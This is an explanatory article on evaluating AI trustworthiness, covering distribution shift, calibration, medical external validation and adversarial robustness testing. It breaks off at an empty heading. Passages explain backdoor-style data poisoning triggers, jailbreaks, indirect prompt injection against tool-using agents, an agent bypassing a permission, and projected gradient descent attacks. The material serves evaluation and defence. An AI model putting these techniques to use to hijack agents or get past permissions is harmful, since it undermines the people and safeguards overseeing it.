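# Evaluating the trustworthiness of AI systems under attack and changed conditions

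## What clean accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Evaluating the trustworthiness of an AI system means finding out whether people have good reason to rely on it for their intended use. Most evaluations begin by measuring accuracy. Testers give a trained model questions with known answers and count the correct replies. In use, the system meets conditions that this test leaves out. A hospital may replace its scanners, or someone may alter an image to get a wrong diagnosis. An office assistant that runs on a language model, a program that produces text, may read an email that a stranger wrote to manipulate it. Evaluators need separate tests for these conditions, and for some of them they can also use mathematical proofs.

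### Clean accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Its developers train it on examples with known labels and hold some examples back as a test set. The test distribution, written P here, is the source of those test cases with all its regularities: the mix of patients, the make of the scanner, the habits of the people who prepare the slides. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unmodified test data from the same distribution as the training data. For a classifier f and n test cases, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ,

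$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If the test cases are independent draws from P and played no part in training or choosing the model, the score estimates the probability that the model will answer the next case from P correctly. A score of 96% on 1,000 cases, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 94.8% to 97.2% for that probability. A high score also shows that the model did more than memorise its training examples, since memorising them would not help with the held-back cases.

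That estimate applies only to P. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), therefore asks testers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use. Even within P, an average can hide poor accuracy on rare cases. An overall score of 96% could mean 99% on a common type of tumour and 40% on a rare type that makes up one case in twenty.

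### Accuracy on shifted data and accuracy under attack

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system met in training or testing and the data it meets in use. To measure its effect, testers collect m labelled cases from the new source, Q, and take the same average:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{Q}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_j)=y'_j],\qquad (x'_j,y'_j)\sim Q.$$

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) uses Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of lymph node tissue. A model learns to recognise breast cancer in images from three hospitals. The validation images come from a fourth hospital and the test images from a fifth.

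Attacks need another formula, because an attacker picks the change that does the most damage. Testers first have to write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks that NIST publishes, sort attackers along similar lines. One attacker may control part of the training data; another may have nothing more than the ability to send the finished model queries and read the replies. For image classifiers the threat model is often a limit on how far each pixel may move. If S(x) stands for all the altered versions of x that the threat model permits, robust accuracy is

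$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{z\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(z)=y_i].$$

For each test case, the minimum is 1 if the classifier answers correctly on every permitted version, and 0 otherwise. The formula then averages these values over the test cases, as before. Since S(x) normally includes the unaltered input, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Testers can seldom check every member of S(x), so they search for a version that fools the classifier. If one exists but they don't find any, they wrongly count the case as a success, and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

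### Two classifiers

In this invented example, a hospital is choosing between two classifiers, A and B, that look for tumours in tissue images. Half of the images contain a tumour. The hospital tests both classifiers on its own held-back images, on images from a second hospital, and on its own images after an attacker has shifted each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness steps.

| Test | Classifier A | Classifier B |
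|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96% | 91% |
| Accuracy at the second hospital | 55% | 84% |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 48% |

On clean data, A makes 40 mistakes per thousand images and B makes 90, so a buyer who looks only at that row would choose A. At the second hospital, A is barely better than chance, possibly because it learned the first hospital's staining colours along with the shape of the cells, and the colours were no help elsewhere. Under attack, for every image, some change too small for most people to notice makes A give a wrong answer.

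Whether A or B is the better purchase depends on where the images will come from. If a fraction q of them come from the second hospital and nobody attacks, A's overall accuracy is 96 − 41q per cent and B's is 91 − 7q per cent. A therefore makes fewer mistakes in total when q is below 5/34, or about 15%, and B makes fewer when it is above. This calculation is possible because performance under shift is an average-case question, so testers can weight cases by how often they arrive.

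The last row of the table concerns the worst case, where such weighting does not work. Suppose that one permitted alteration in a million fools a classifier on a given image. A tester who tries 1,000 alterations at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it and will nearly always report that the image is safe. An attacker who searches methodically may find it every time, so its rarity offers little protection. Vassilev and colleagues likewise equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. Strictly, though, robust accuracy combines the two, because it takes the worst case over permitted alterations for each ordinary test case and then averages the results. It does not measure what happens when an attacker strikes at the second hospital. Corso and colleagues attacked only images from the original distribution, deliberately leaving out the combination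 of attack and changed conditions so as not to confuse the two effects.

Real classifiers show part of the same pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 ordinary image models with versions given adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. Average clean accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74, but the share of that accuracy that survived two standard attacks rose from 0.12 to 0.52. Accuracy on images in unfamiliar styles, also relative to clean accuracy, rose only from 0.60 to 0.63. The invented B is therefore a slightly optimistic example, because adversarial training improves resistance to attack without improving resistance to shift much.

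### Confidence, training data and actions

Accuracy also leaves out how confident the model was in each answer. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives a medical example in which a model assigns some images less than a 1% chance of containing a tumour. If the model is well calibrated, fewer than 1% of those images should contain one. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. If classifier A kept reporting 96% confidence at the second hospital while being right 55% of the time, its calibration error there would be at least 0.41, and doctors would get no warning from the confidence figures.

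Clean accuracy can miss data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. In one form, an attacker teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears, such as a small square of white pixels. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would become suspicious. A clean test set will therefore hardly ever contain it, and the poisoned model can keep its full clean accuracy.

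Language models can also be attacked through text. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its own rules, for example by talking it out of a refusal. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows it as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, since they also count injections that the user types. These attacks are more dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results, because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent can also reach the correct final answer through an unsafe tool call or by bypassing a permission, so a count of correct outcomes misses the harm.

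### Trustworthiness as a profile

These measurements describe different things, so it makes sense to treat trustworthiness as a profile of properties. The profile describes the whole deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and human supervisors. A filter in front of a weak model may stop an attack that the model alone would not withstand, and carelessly granted permissions may cancel the advantages of a strong one. The international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723, which *Update Opacity* (2026) quotes, defines trustworthiness as the ability to "meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Under that definition, reliability, meaning correct functioning over time, is only one part of trustworthiness.

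Authors divide the profile differently. NIST lists seven characteristics, including safety, privacy, fairness, and security and resilience. TrustLLM, a benchmark for language models, has eight dimensions, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026). For agents, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) uses five, and Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a different five in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*. The differences go beyond labels. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, found transparency in 21 of 43 papers, robustness and security in four each, and safety in three. A researcher from that field and one who studies attacks can both write about trustworthy AI while sharing almost no measurements.

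Corso and colleagues kept to properties they could measure on a model, and put each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Property | How Corso and colleagues scored it |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | Clean accuracy |
| Distribution-shift robustness | Accuracy on shifted data divided by clean accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under four attack methods divided by clean accuracy |
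| Calibration | 1 minus the average calibration error, after division by 0.5 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | How well the model's outputs separate normal inputs from foreign ones, averaged over four detection methods |

In out-of-distribution detection, the system should flag inputs unrelated to its task, such as a satellite photograph given to a tumour classifier, instead of answering. The divisor 0.5 in the calibration row comes from the extreme case of a two-way classifier that is right half the time and always 100% confident.

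The researchers scored more than 500 models on three tasks: identifying animal species in camera-trap photographs, land use in satellite images, and cancer in the Camelyon17 tissue images. They then measured how well one score predicts another using R², the share of variation in one score that a straight line through the other accounts for. R² was below 0.2 for most pairs, and the highest value for any pair on any task was 0.37. The main recurring exception was a positive link between shift robustness and calibration. Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative link.

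The result depends on two choices in the method. Dividing by clean accuracy removes much of what the scores would otherwise have in common; on the animal and satellite tasks, raw accuracy on shifted data rose fairly steadily with clean accuracy. The researchers also grouped the models by training approach and subtracted each group's average before comparing them, which removes any advantage an approach has on several scores at once. The low R² values therefore apply to models trained with the same general approach, among which a good result on one property is poor evidence about the others.

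Hesse and colleagues compared 326 image models on nine properties without that subtraction. They found that most properties improve together, and that clean accuracy and adversarial robustness are positively correlated. With 326 models, a rank correlation of about 0.11 is statistically significant, so some of these links may be weak. Adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with calibration or with either kind of shift robustness they measured. The two studies differ on the general trend, but both imply that a test under attack cannot replace a test on shifted data.

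CSET, which funded the work of Corso and colleagues, warned regulators more bluntly that a single test procedure for "reliability" would be a mistake. Its reasoning was that nearly every change to training improved one metric at a time, so properties that nobody measures may not improve at all. CSET's account somewhat oversimplifies the results. It reports no clear gain in calibration from training on slightly edited copies of the images, but in the paper, the best models trained this way improved most in calibration. Both accounts name one broad remedy, which is to take a model already trained on a large general dataset and adapt it to the task.

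Corso and colleagues also averaged their five scores, with equal weights, into one "holistic reliability" score, and conceded that the average loses detail. For example, a model with perfect marks on four properties and zero under attack would score 0.8. NIST, by contrast, calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends reporting stress tests separately from ordinary ones. Corso and colleagues set no pass mark because the acceptable level depends on the use. Aviation can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while some medical settings tolerate far higher rates where the alternative is also risky.

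## Testing on data that differ from the training data

In the invented example, classifier A scored 96% at its own hospital and 55% at a second one. The buyer cannot tell from those two figures how the hospitals differ, and the remedy depends on the difference. The second hospital may stain its slides differently, see fewer tumours, or use a different rule for what counts as malignant.

### Shifts in inputs, class frequencies and labels

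Inputs x and labels y have a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while P(y|x), the relation between inputs and labels, stays the same. For example, a new stain alters the colours of the images, but a given pattern of cells is as likely to be cancer as before. In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Tumours are rarer at a screening clinic than at a cancer centre, but they look the same in both places. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, for example because pathologists redefine malignancy and the same image gets a different label. Real shifts usually combine these types.

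Testers can calculate the effect of pure label shift without collecting new images. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of tumours and clears 80% of healthy images. If half of the images contain a tumour, its accuracy is 85% and 82% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% contain one, accuracy falls to 80.5% and only 19% of the alarms are correct, although the classifier has not changed. Testers cannot calculate the effect of concept shift this way. Some of the old labels are now wrong, so someone has to label new cases under the new rule.

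For other shifts, testers need new data. One method is to collect a second test set with new cases but the same kinds of sources and labelling instructions as the first. A lower score on the second set suggests that the original score depended partly on chance features of the first set, or that developers had gradually tuned their models to the first set.

Corrupting existing images takes less work than collecting new ones. Testers add blur, noise or compression at several strengths and plot the model's accuracy against strength. They already know the labels, and they can vary one cause at a time. However, computed blur may not resemble blur from a dirty lens, and a corruption test covers only changes in the inputs.

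Testers can also hold out a whole place, period or group, as Camelyon17 does with its fifth hospital. They have to separate the data by hospital before training, because a random split would put images from every hospital in both the training and test sets, and the test would measure clean accuracy again. Testing on a held-out hospital is close to real use, but stain, scanner and patients all change together, so testers cannot tell which of them caused a drop in accuracy. Shifts can also come from mixing several data sources or, for agents, from a user wording the same instruction differently, and both need separate tests.

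### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 Miller and colleagues reported that accuracy on clean data often predicts accuracy on shifted data, which could save money on all these tests. They plotted many models with clean accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and the points lay close to a straight line. Nearly every model did worse on the shifted data, but the models that did better on clean data also did better on shifted data. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line".

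The line is straight only after each accuracy a is converted to Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probit scale stretches the region near 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is about nine times as long as the step from 70% to 71%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022; ID means in-distribution and OOD means out-of-distribution) describes an explanation by Mania and Sra. A line appears if cases are about as likely to occur in one dataset as in the other, and if a weaker model is seldom right on a case that a stronger model gets wrong. Both conditions are plausible when the shift is mild.

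Effective robustness is the departure from the line. Testers fit the line to a set of ordinary models and subtract the accuracy on the line from the accuracy they measure:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_Q(f)-\Phi\!\left(\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))+\beta\right).$$

Suppose the hospital has tested thirty older classifiers at both sites and fitted a line to the results, with α = 0.9 and β = −0.6 (invented figures). Classifier B has a clean accuracy of 91%, and Φ⁻¹(0.91) is 1.34. The line gives 0.9 × 1.34 − 0.6 = 0.61, which converts back to 73% accuracy. B scored 84% at the second hospital, so its effective robustness is about +11 points. For classifier A, the line gives 84%, but A scored 55%, so its effective robustness is about −29 points.

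Researchers use effective robustness to find out whether a training method improves accuracy under shift by more than would be expected from its gain in clean accuracy. It is not a guide to which model to buy. A poor classifier with 60% accuracy at both hospitals would have an effective robustness of about +25 points, more than twice B's, but would make far more mistakes than B at either site. A gain in effective robustness may also be temporary. Andreassen and colleagues, as summarised by Teney and colleagues, found that models with broad earlier training rise above the line when developers begin adapting them to a task, but are back on it by the end.

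### When the line fails

A later large study by Wenzel and colleagues found a rising line on only some datasets. Teney and colleagues describe the patterns in that study and add another, a falling line, which Wenzel and colleagues had looked for but not found.

| Pattern across models | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy rises with clean accuracy | Mild shift |
| Similar clean accuracy, widely different shifted accuracy | The training data allow several solutions, and only some work elsewhere |
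| Low shifted accuracy for every model | Severe shift |
| No clear trend | Several solutions, some of them poor even on clean data |
| Shifted accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises | A clue that helps on clean data misleads on shifted data |

A calculation shows how the falling line can arise. Suppose cell shape gives the right answer for 85% of images at every hospital, while stain colour gives it for 95% at the training hospitals and 40% at a new one. If a model uses colour on a share w of the images and shape on the rest, its clean accuracy is 85 + 10w per cent and its shifted accuracy is 85 − 45w per cent. Each point gained in clean accuracy then lowers accuracy at the new hospital by 4.5 points, so a developer who picks the model with the highest clean accuracy will pick the least accurate one for the new hospital.

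Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting values, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from ten further random starts for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. To get more varied models, they also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty whenever two layers in a set relied on the same features. For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The trade-off was obvious among the more varied models, where accuracy at the new hospital rose with clean accuracy up to a point, then fell.

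The ordinary models differed little in clean accuracy, so some of the falling trends are visible only in enlarged plots, which helps to explain why earlier studies missed them. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends vanished and the points formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had seen. Four of five further datasets also showed inverse correlations, to varying degrees, with standard training methods and without the penalty. A developer can avoid the trap by using some labelled shifted data to choose between models, but the final test then needs a separate shifted set.

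Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images. They used a training set that Shi and colleagues had designed so that geographic region partly predicted the label, added label noise with a probability of 0.5, and tested on the original, less biased images. Among models that fitted every noisy training label, those with higher clean accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. This reversal required both the noise and the misleading link between region and label. The slope was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the models from fitting all the noisy labels.

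For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove part of the mechanism. The features that truly determine the label cannot account for a wrong label, so a model that memorises wrong labels has to put weight on irrelevant features. A shift then moves those features. For an input that the classifier places in the positive class, the probability that the shift pushes it out of that class is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

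$$\Gamma=\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma-C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

Here n is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on them. The term γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score any positive input receives. The bound holds when C is no larger than nτγ. Γ grows with n, and an error becomes nearly certain. More data may not help. In the researchers' linear simulation with label noise, larger training sets raised accuracy on clean data but lowered it on shifted data. A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, however, and in a second experiment, on coloured images of handwritten digits, low noise left the slope positive.

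### Recent tests on user prompts and tables

The inputs to a language model shift whenever new people start using it. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) built a test method called LENS from WildChat, a collection of one million real requests to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers divided the English requests by period, type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote) and location, and formed 192 pairs of training and test data. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

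Seegmiller and Preum then compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model trained on data from the test users' own period, group or place. Both models answered 100 requests per pair, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They also measured how far the requests had shifted using MAUVE, a score of similarity between two collections of text. Two random samples of WildChat score 0.96.

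| Shift | Pairs | Average MAUVE | Losses to the oracle | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". That figure is the average share of comparisons lost. It doesn't measure how much worse the answers were, since a model could lose every comparison by a small margin. The oracle is also a strong baseline, because it was trained on the same population used in the test. The results show a large benefit from training on the right users' requests, at least for small models whose answers were compared by one automated judge.

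The losses over time may be milder partly because the two models' training data came from overlapping periods. In the time comparisons, the oracle was trained on data from all months up to the test month, including the months that supplied the other model's data. In the other comparisons, the two models were trained on data from different populations. Within the time category, the shift measured by MAUVE and the losses both grew with the delay, but MAUVE predicted losses poorly across categories. User groups differed least in their wording and still produced losses of 87%. A company that monitors only the similarity of incoming requests could therefore miss a serious problem with a new group of users.

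For data in rows and columns, the evidence is closer to the original line. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. The models predicted loan repayment, where the shifted data had different class frequencies; raised blood lead in children, where the level of household poverty differed; and voter turnout, where the southern United States was held out. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

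The gap between clean and shifted AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. It was largest for blood lead and smallest for turnout, where two of the nine models required too many resources to run. Models with a higher clean AUC tended to have a higher shifted AUC. Models pre-trained on real tables had the best scores in both conditions, but their gaps were no smaller. Loza and colleagues write that every model did worse under shift, but their breakdown by training approach includes a few slight improvements.

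The loan result needs careful interpretation for two reasons. First, AUC compares positive cases with negative ones, so a change in class frequencies alone would not alter its expected value. A real drop means that something else changed too. Second, the clean test set had only 278 cases. With evenly balanced classes, the standard error of an AUC near 0.72 would be about 0.03, as large as many of the gaps.

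### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers call testing an algorithm at another institution external validation. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared internal and external scores for 86 algorithms from 83 studies. Seventy of them (81%, an often-repeated figure) did worse externally. On a scale from 0 to 1, 42 algorithms (49%) dropped by at least 0.05, including 21 (24%) that dropped by at least 0.10. The researchers found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop.

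The 81% includes decreases of any size. If an algorithm worked equally well in both places, chance alone would make its external score lower about half the time, so the 49% and 24% are more informative. The 86 algorithms were also assessed with different performance measures, which Yu and colleagues could not pool, and the external datasets were typically smaller, which makes chance differences in either direction larger. Yu and colleagues advise suspicion of higher external scores, because test cases may have leaked into the training data or the external patients may be unrepresentative.

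In other reviews, too, most losses were modest and some were severe. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) found an average fall of 6% across the 77 studies that had both scores, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six newer studies that met their criteria, with a median drop in AUC of about 0.03. They stress losses of specificity, the share of healthy patients a system correctly clears. In one study of neck fractures, specificity fell from 94% to 70%, though the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points because only 50 patients had no fracture. Four studies reported both specificity and sensitivity, the share of sick patients a system detects. In two of them, specificity rose and sensitivity fell. Hospitals should therefore check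 the alarm threshold on local patients, because AUC does not measure how well a system performs at a particular threshold.

Average performance across studies is a poor guide to how a system will perform at a particular hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) found a pooled sensitivity of 0.92 in 20 studies with internal tests only and 0.90 in nine with external tests. However, the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. The performance of a single product can also vary widely. In *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues (2025) describe a fracture detector, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that had a sensitivity of about 90% in one large study and about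 55% in a later evaluation in routine use.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) tested heart-sound models on two outside datasets. Nine deep networks had internal AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their performance diverged sharply on the outside data. No one could have predicted these differences from the internal scores. The AUC of a simpler model, a random forest, fell from 0.69 to 0.32 on one of the outside datasets. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model tended to give healthy patients higher scores than sick ones.

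### Worst-group accuracy

When testers know which groups matter, they can score each group separately and report the lowest result:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}}(f)=\min_{g}\mathrm{Acc}_g(f).$$

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on overall accuracy when the proportions of the groups change but nothing changes within each group. If the new proportions are q_g, overall accuracy is the weighted average Σ q_g Acc_g, which cannot fall below the lowest Acc_g. The earlier classifier that averaged 96%, with 99% on a common tumour and 40% on a rare one, would average 69.5% at a specialist clinic where half the cases are of the rare type, and it could not score below 40% on any mixture of the two.

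Programs that outline skin lesions can be less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites work by Benčević and colleagues in which the overlap between the computed outline and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin.

The lowest group score is unreliable when groups are small. If a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of ten groups, and testers have 50 cases per group, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 83% by chance alone. Testers therefore need enough cases in every group, and they also have to define the groups beforehand. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) avoids this second requirement by having a program cluster benchmark questions by how similarly a language model responds to them. Its score, HARMONY, approaches 1 when the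 model's accuracy is even across clusters and no cluster dominates. HARMONY varied widely across 19 benchmarks. Removing over-represented questions changed the accuracy considerably on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed comparatively stable. HARMONY measures how well an average represents one benchmark, but not how the model performs on data from elsewhere.

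### Calibration and abstention under shift

A model can keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become wrong. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022) reports a test on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital, of whom 163 had sepsis. The better of two versions of the model had an AUC of 0.84, but there were 1.5 times as many sepsis cases as its probabilities implied, so a doctor who relied on them would have underestimated the danger. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review about an eye cancer, describes a model that had a slightly higher AUC on outside patients (0.861 against 0.849) but poorer calibration.

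Under pure label shift the error follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of positive cases in the training data and π′ the share in the new data, the correct odds are

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a model is well calibrated on data in which half of the images contain a tumour, and is then used at a clinic where 5% do. When the model reports a 90% probability of a tumour, the reported odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.05/0.95 to correct for the lower prevalence gives odds of 0.47 to 1, or a probability of 32%. The correction does not change the ranking of the images, so the AUC stays the same, and a tester who checks only AUC will not notice that the reported probabilities are too high.

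Many developers plan to handle unfamiliar cases by letting the system abstain. It answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Testers need to measure both coverage (the share of cases the system answers) and accuracy among the answered cases, since either can change when the data shift. In an invented example, a classifier at its home hospital answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 8 of them wrong. At a second hospital, it answers 780 of 1,000 and gets 210 wrong. Accuracy falls from 99% to 73%, but coverage falls only from 80% to 78%. Staff who watch only the number of referred cases would see nothing unusual. The system can also fail by referring almost every case, which is safer but leaves staff with nearly all the work.

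A model can be highly confident in its wrong answers on unfamiliar data. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained detectors to distinguish human from machine writing, using nine of ten subject areas at a time and testing on the tenth. The detectors labeled many human texts from the unfamiliar area "machine" with near certainty, so a confidence threshold would not have filtered out those errors. In one test on a different benchmark from the one used for training, a detector still had an AUC of 0.920, but it caught only 4.2% of machine texts at a threshold that mislabeled 1% of human texts.

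A system that can decline to answer should be tested on shifted data with the same threshold for declining that it will have in use. Choosing a new threshold on the shifted test cases would hide any failure of the original one. Systems that use conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers, also need this test, because the method's standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases.

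### Shifts that nobody chose to test

Testers can measure only the shifts for which they have data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) examined 169 studies and found that 21 tested their models on patients from another place or an independent group, but none separately tested them on data from a later period. A hospital using one of these models next year would have no direct evidence of how the passage of time affects its performance.

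The number of places tested also limits what testers can conclude. Suppose they draw five hospitals at random from all possible buyers, and a classifier passes at every one. At 95% confidence, they can conclude only that it would fail at no more than about 45% of all possible buyers, because (1 − 0.45)⁵ is about 0.05. More images from the same five hospitals would not improve that bound. The bound also assumes a random draw, but testers usually get the hospitals that agreed to share data, and no sample can include scanners that have not been built yet.

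## Measuring robustness by searching for attacks

Even a strict threat model permits too many alterations for testers to try them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, three per pixel. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 255 and may move up to 8 steps in either direction, it has up to 17 possible settings, and the number of permitted versions of one image can have about 3,780 digits. Testers therefore write a program to search for a permitted version that the classifier gets wrong, which researchers call an adversarial example.

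### The search as an optimisation problem

For images, the threat model usually limits the size of the change δ that the attacker adds to the image x. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single brightness value. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, common limits for small images are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 values in a 32×32 color image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so this ℓ∞ limit allows a larger overall change than the ℓ2 limit, but the ℓ2 limit allows larger changes to a few pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers choose limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

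The program also needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The attack then becomes an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

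The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss tells the program, for each brightness value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every value a small step α in the harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit ε, and repeats:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}L\big(f(x+\delta_t),y\big)\Big).$$

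Suppose a value starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. After four steps upwards the value is 108, and further upward steps have no effect. If the gradient changes sign, the value can come down again. The program also keeps each value within the range of a valid image.

A linear classifier shows why this works much better than random noise. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score changes it by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller.

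### Levels of access

PGD needs the gradient, so the attacker must have the model's weights. Researchers call this white-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two kinds of black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and read replies.

In one kind of query-based attack, the model's replies include scores, such as the probability of each label. The attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one brightness value at a time, but for a small image that takes more than 3,000 queries per step. Trying random changes and keeping those that lower the correct label's score takes fewer queries. In the other kind, the attacker sees only the final label or text and can't tell whether a failed attempt came close.

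Testers often assume white-box access even if real attackers will not have it. An attacker with the weights can do anything an attacker with only queries can do. A model that withstands every white-box attack therefore also withstands every black-box attack within the same limits, but the reverse does not hold.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Let T(x) be the set of altered versions that the attack program tried, a tiny part of the permitted set S(x). The worst result over S(x) is at least as bad as the worst over T(x), so for any set of test images

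$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{z\in T(x_i)}\mathbf 1[f(z)=y_i].$$

The right-hand side is the robust accuracy that testers measure. It is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but when an attack fails, testers can't tell whether the image is safe or the search was poor. PGD can stop at a small local peak of the loss while a much higher peak lies elsewhere in the permitted set. It can also fail because testers chose a bad step size or too few steps.

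Finding a network's exact robust accuracy is impractical. Croce and colleagues cite results showing that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. Mathematical certificates can give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. In a favourable case on the RobustBench leaderboard, a small network has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value on those test images lies between the two. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

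### Combining two attacks

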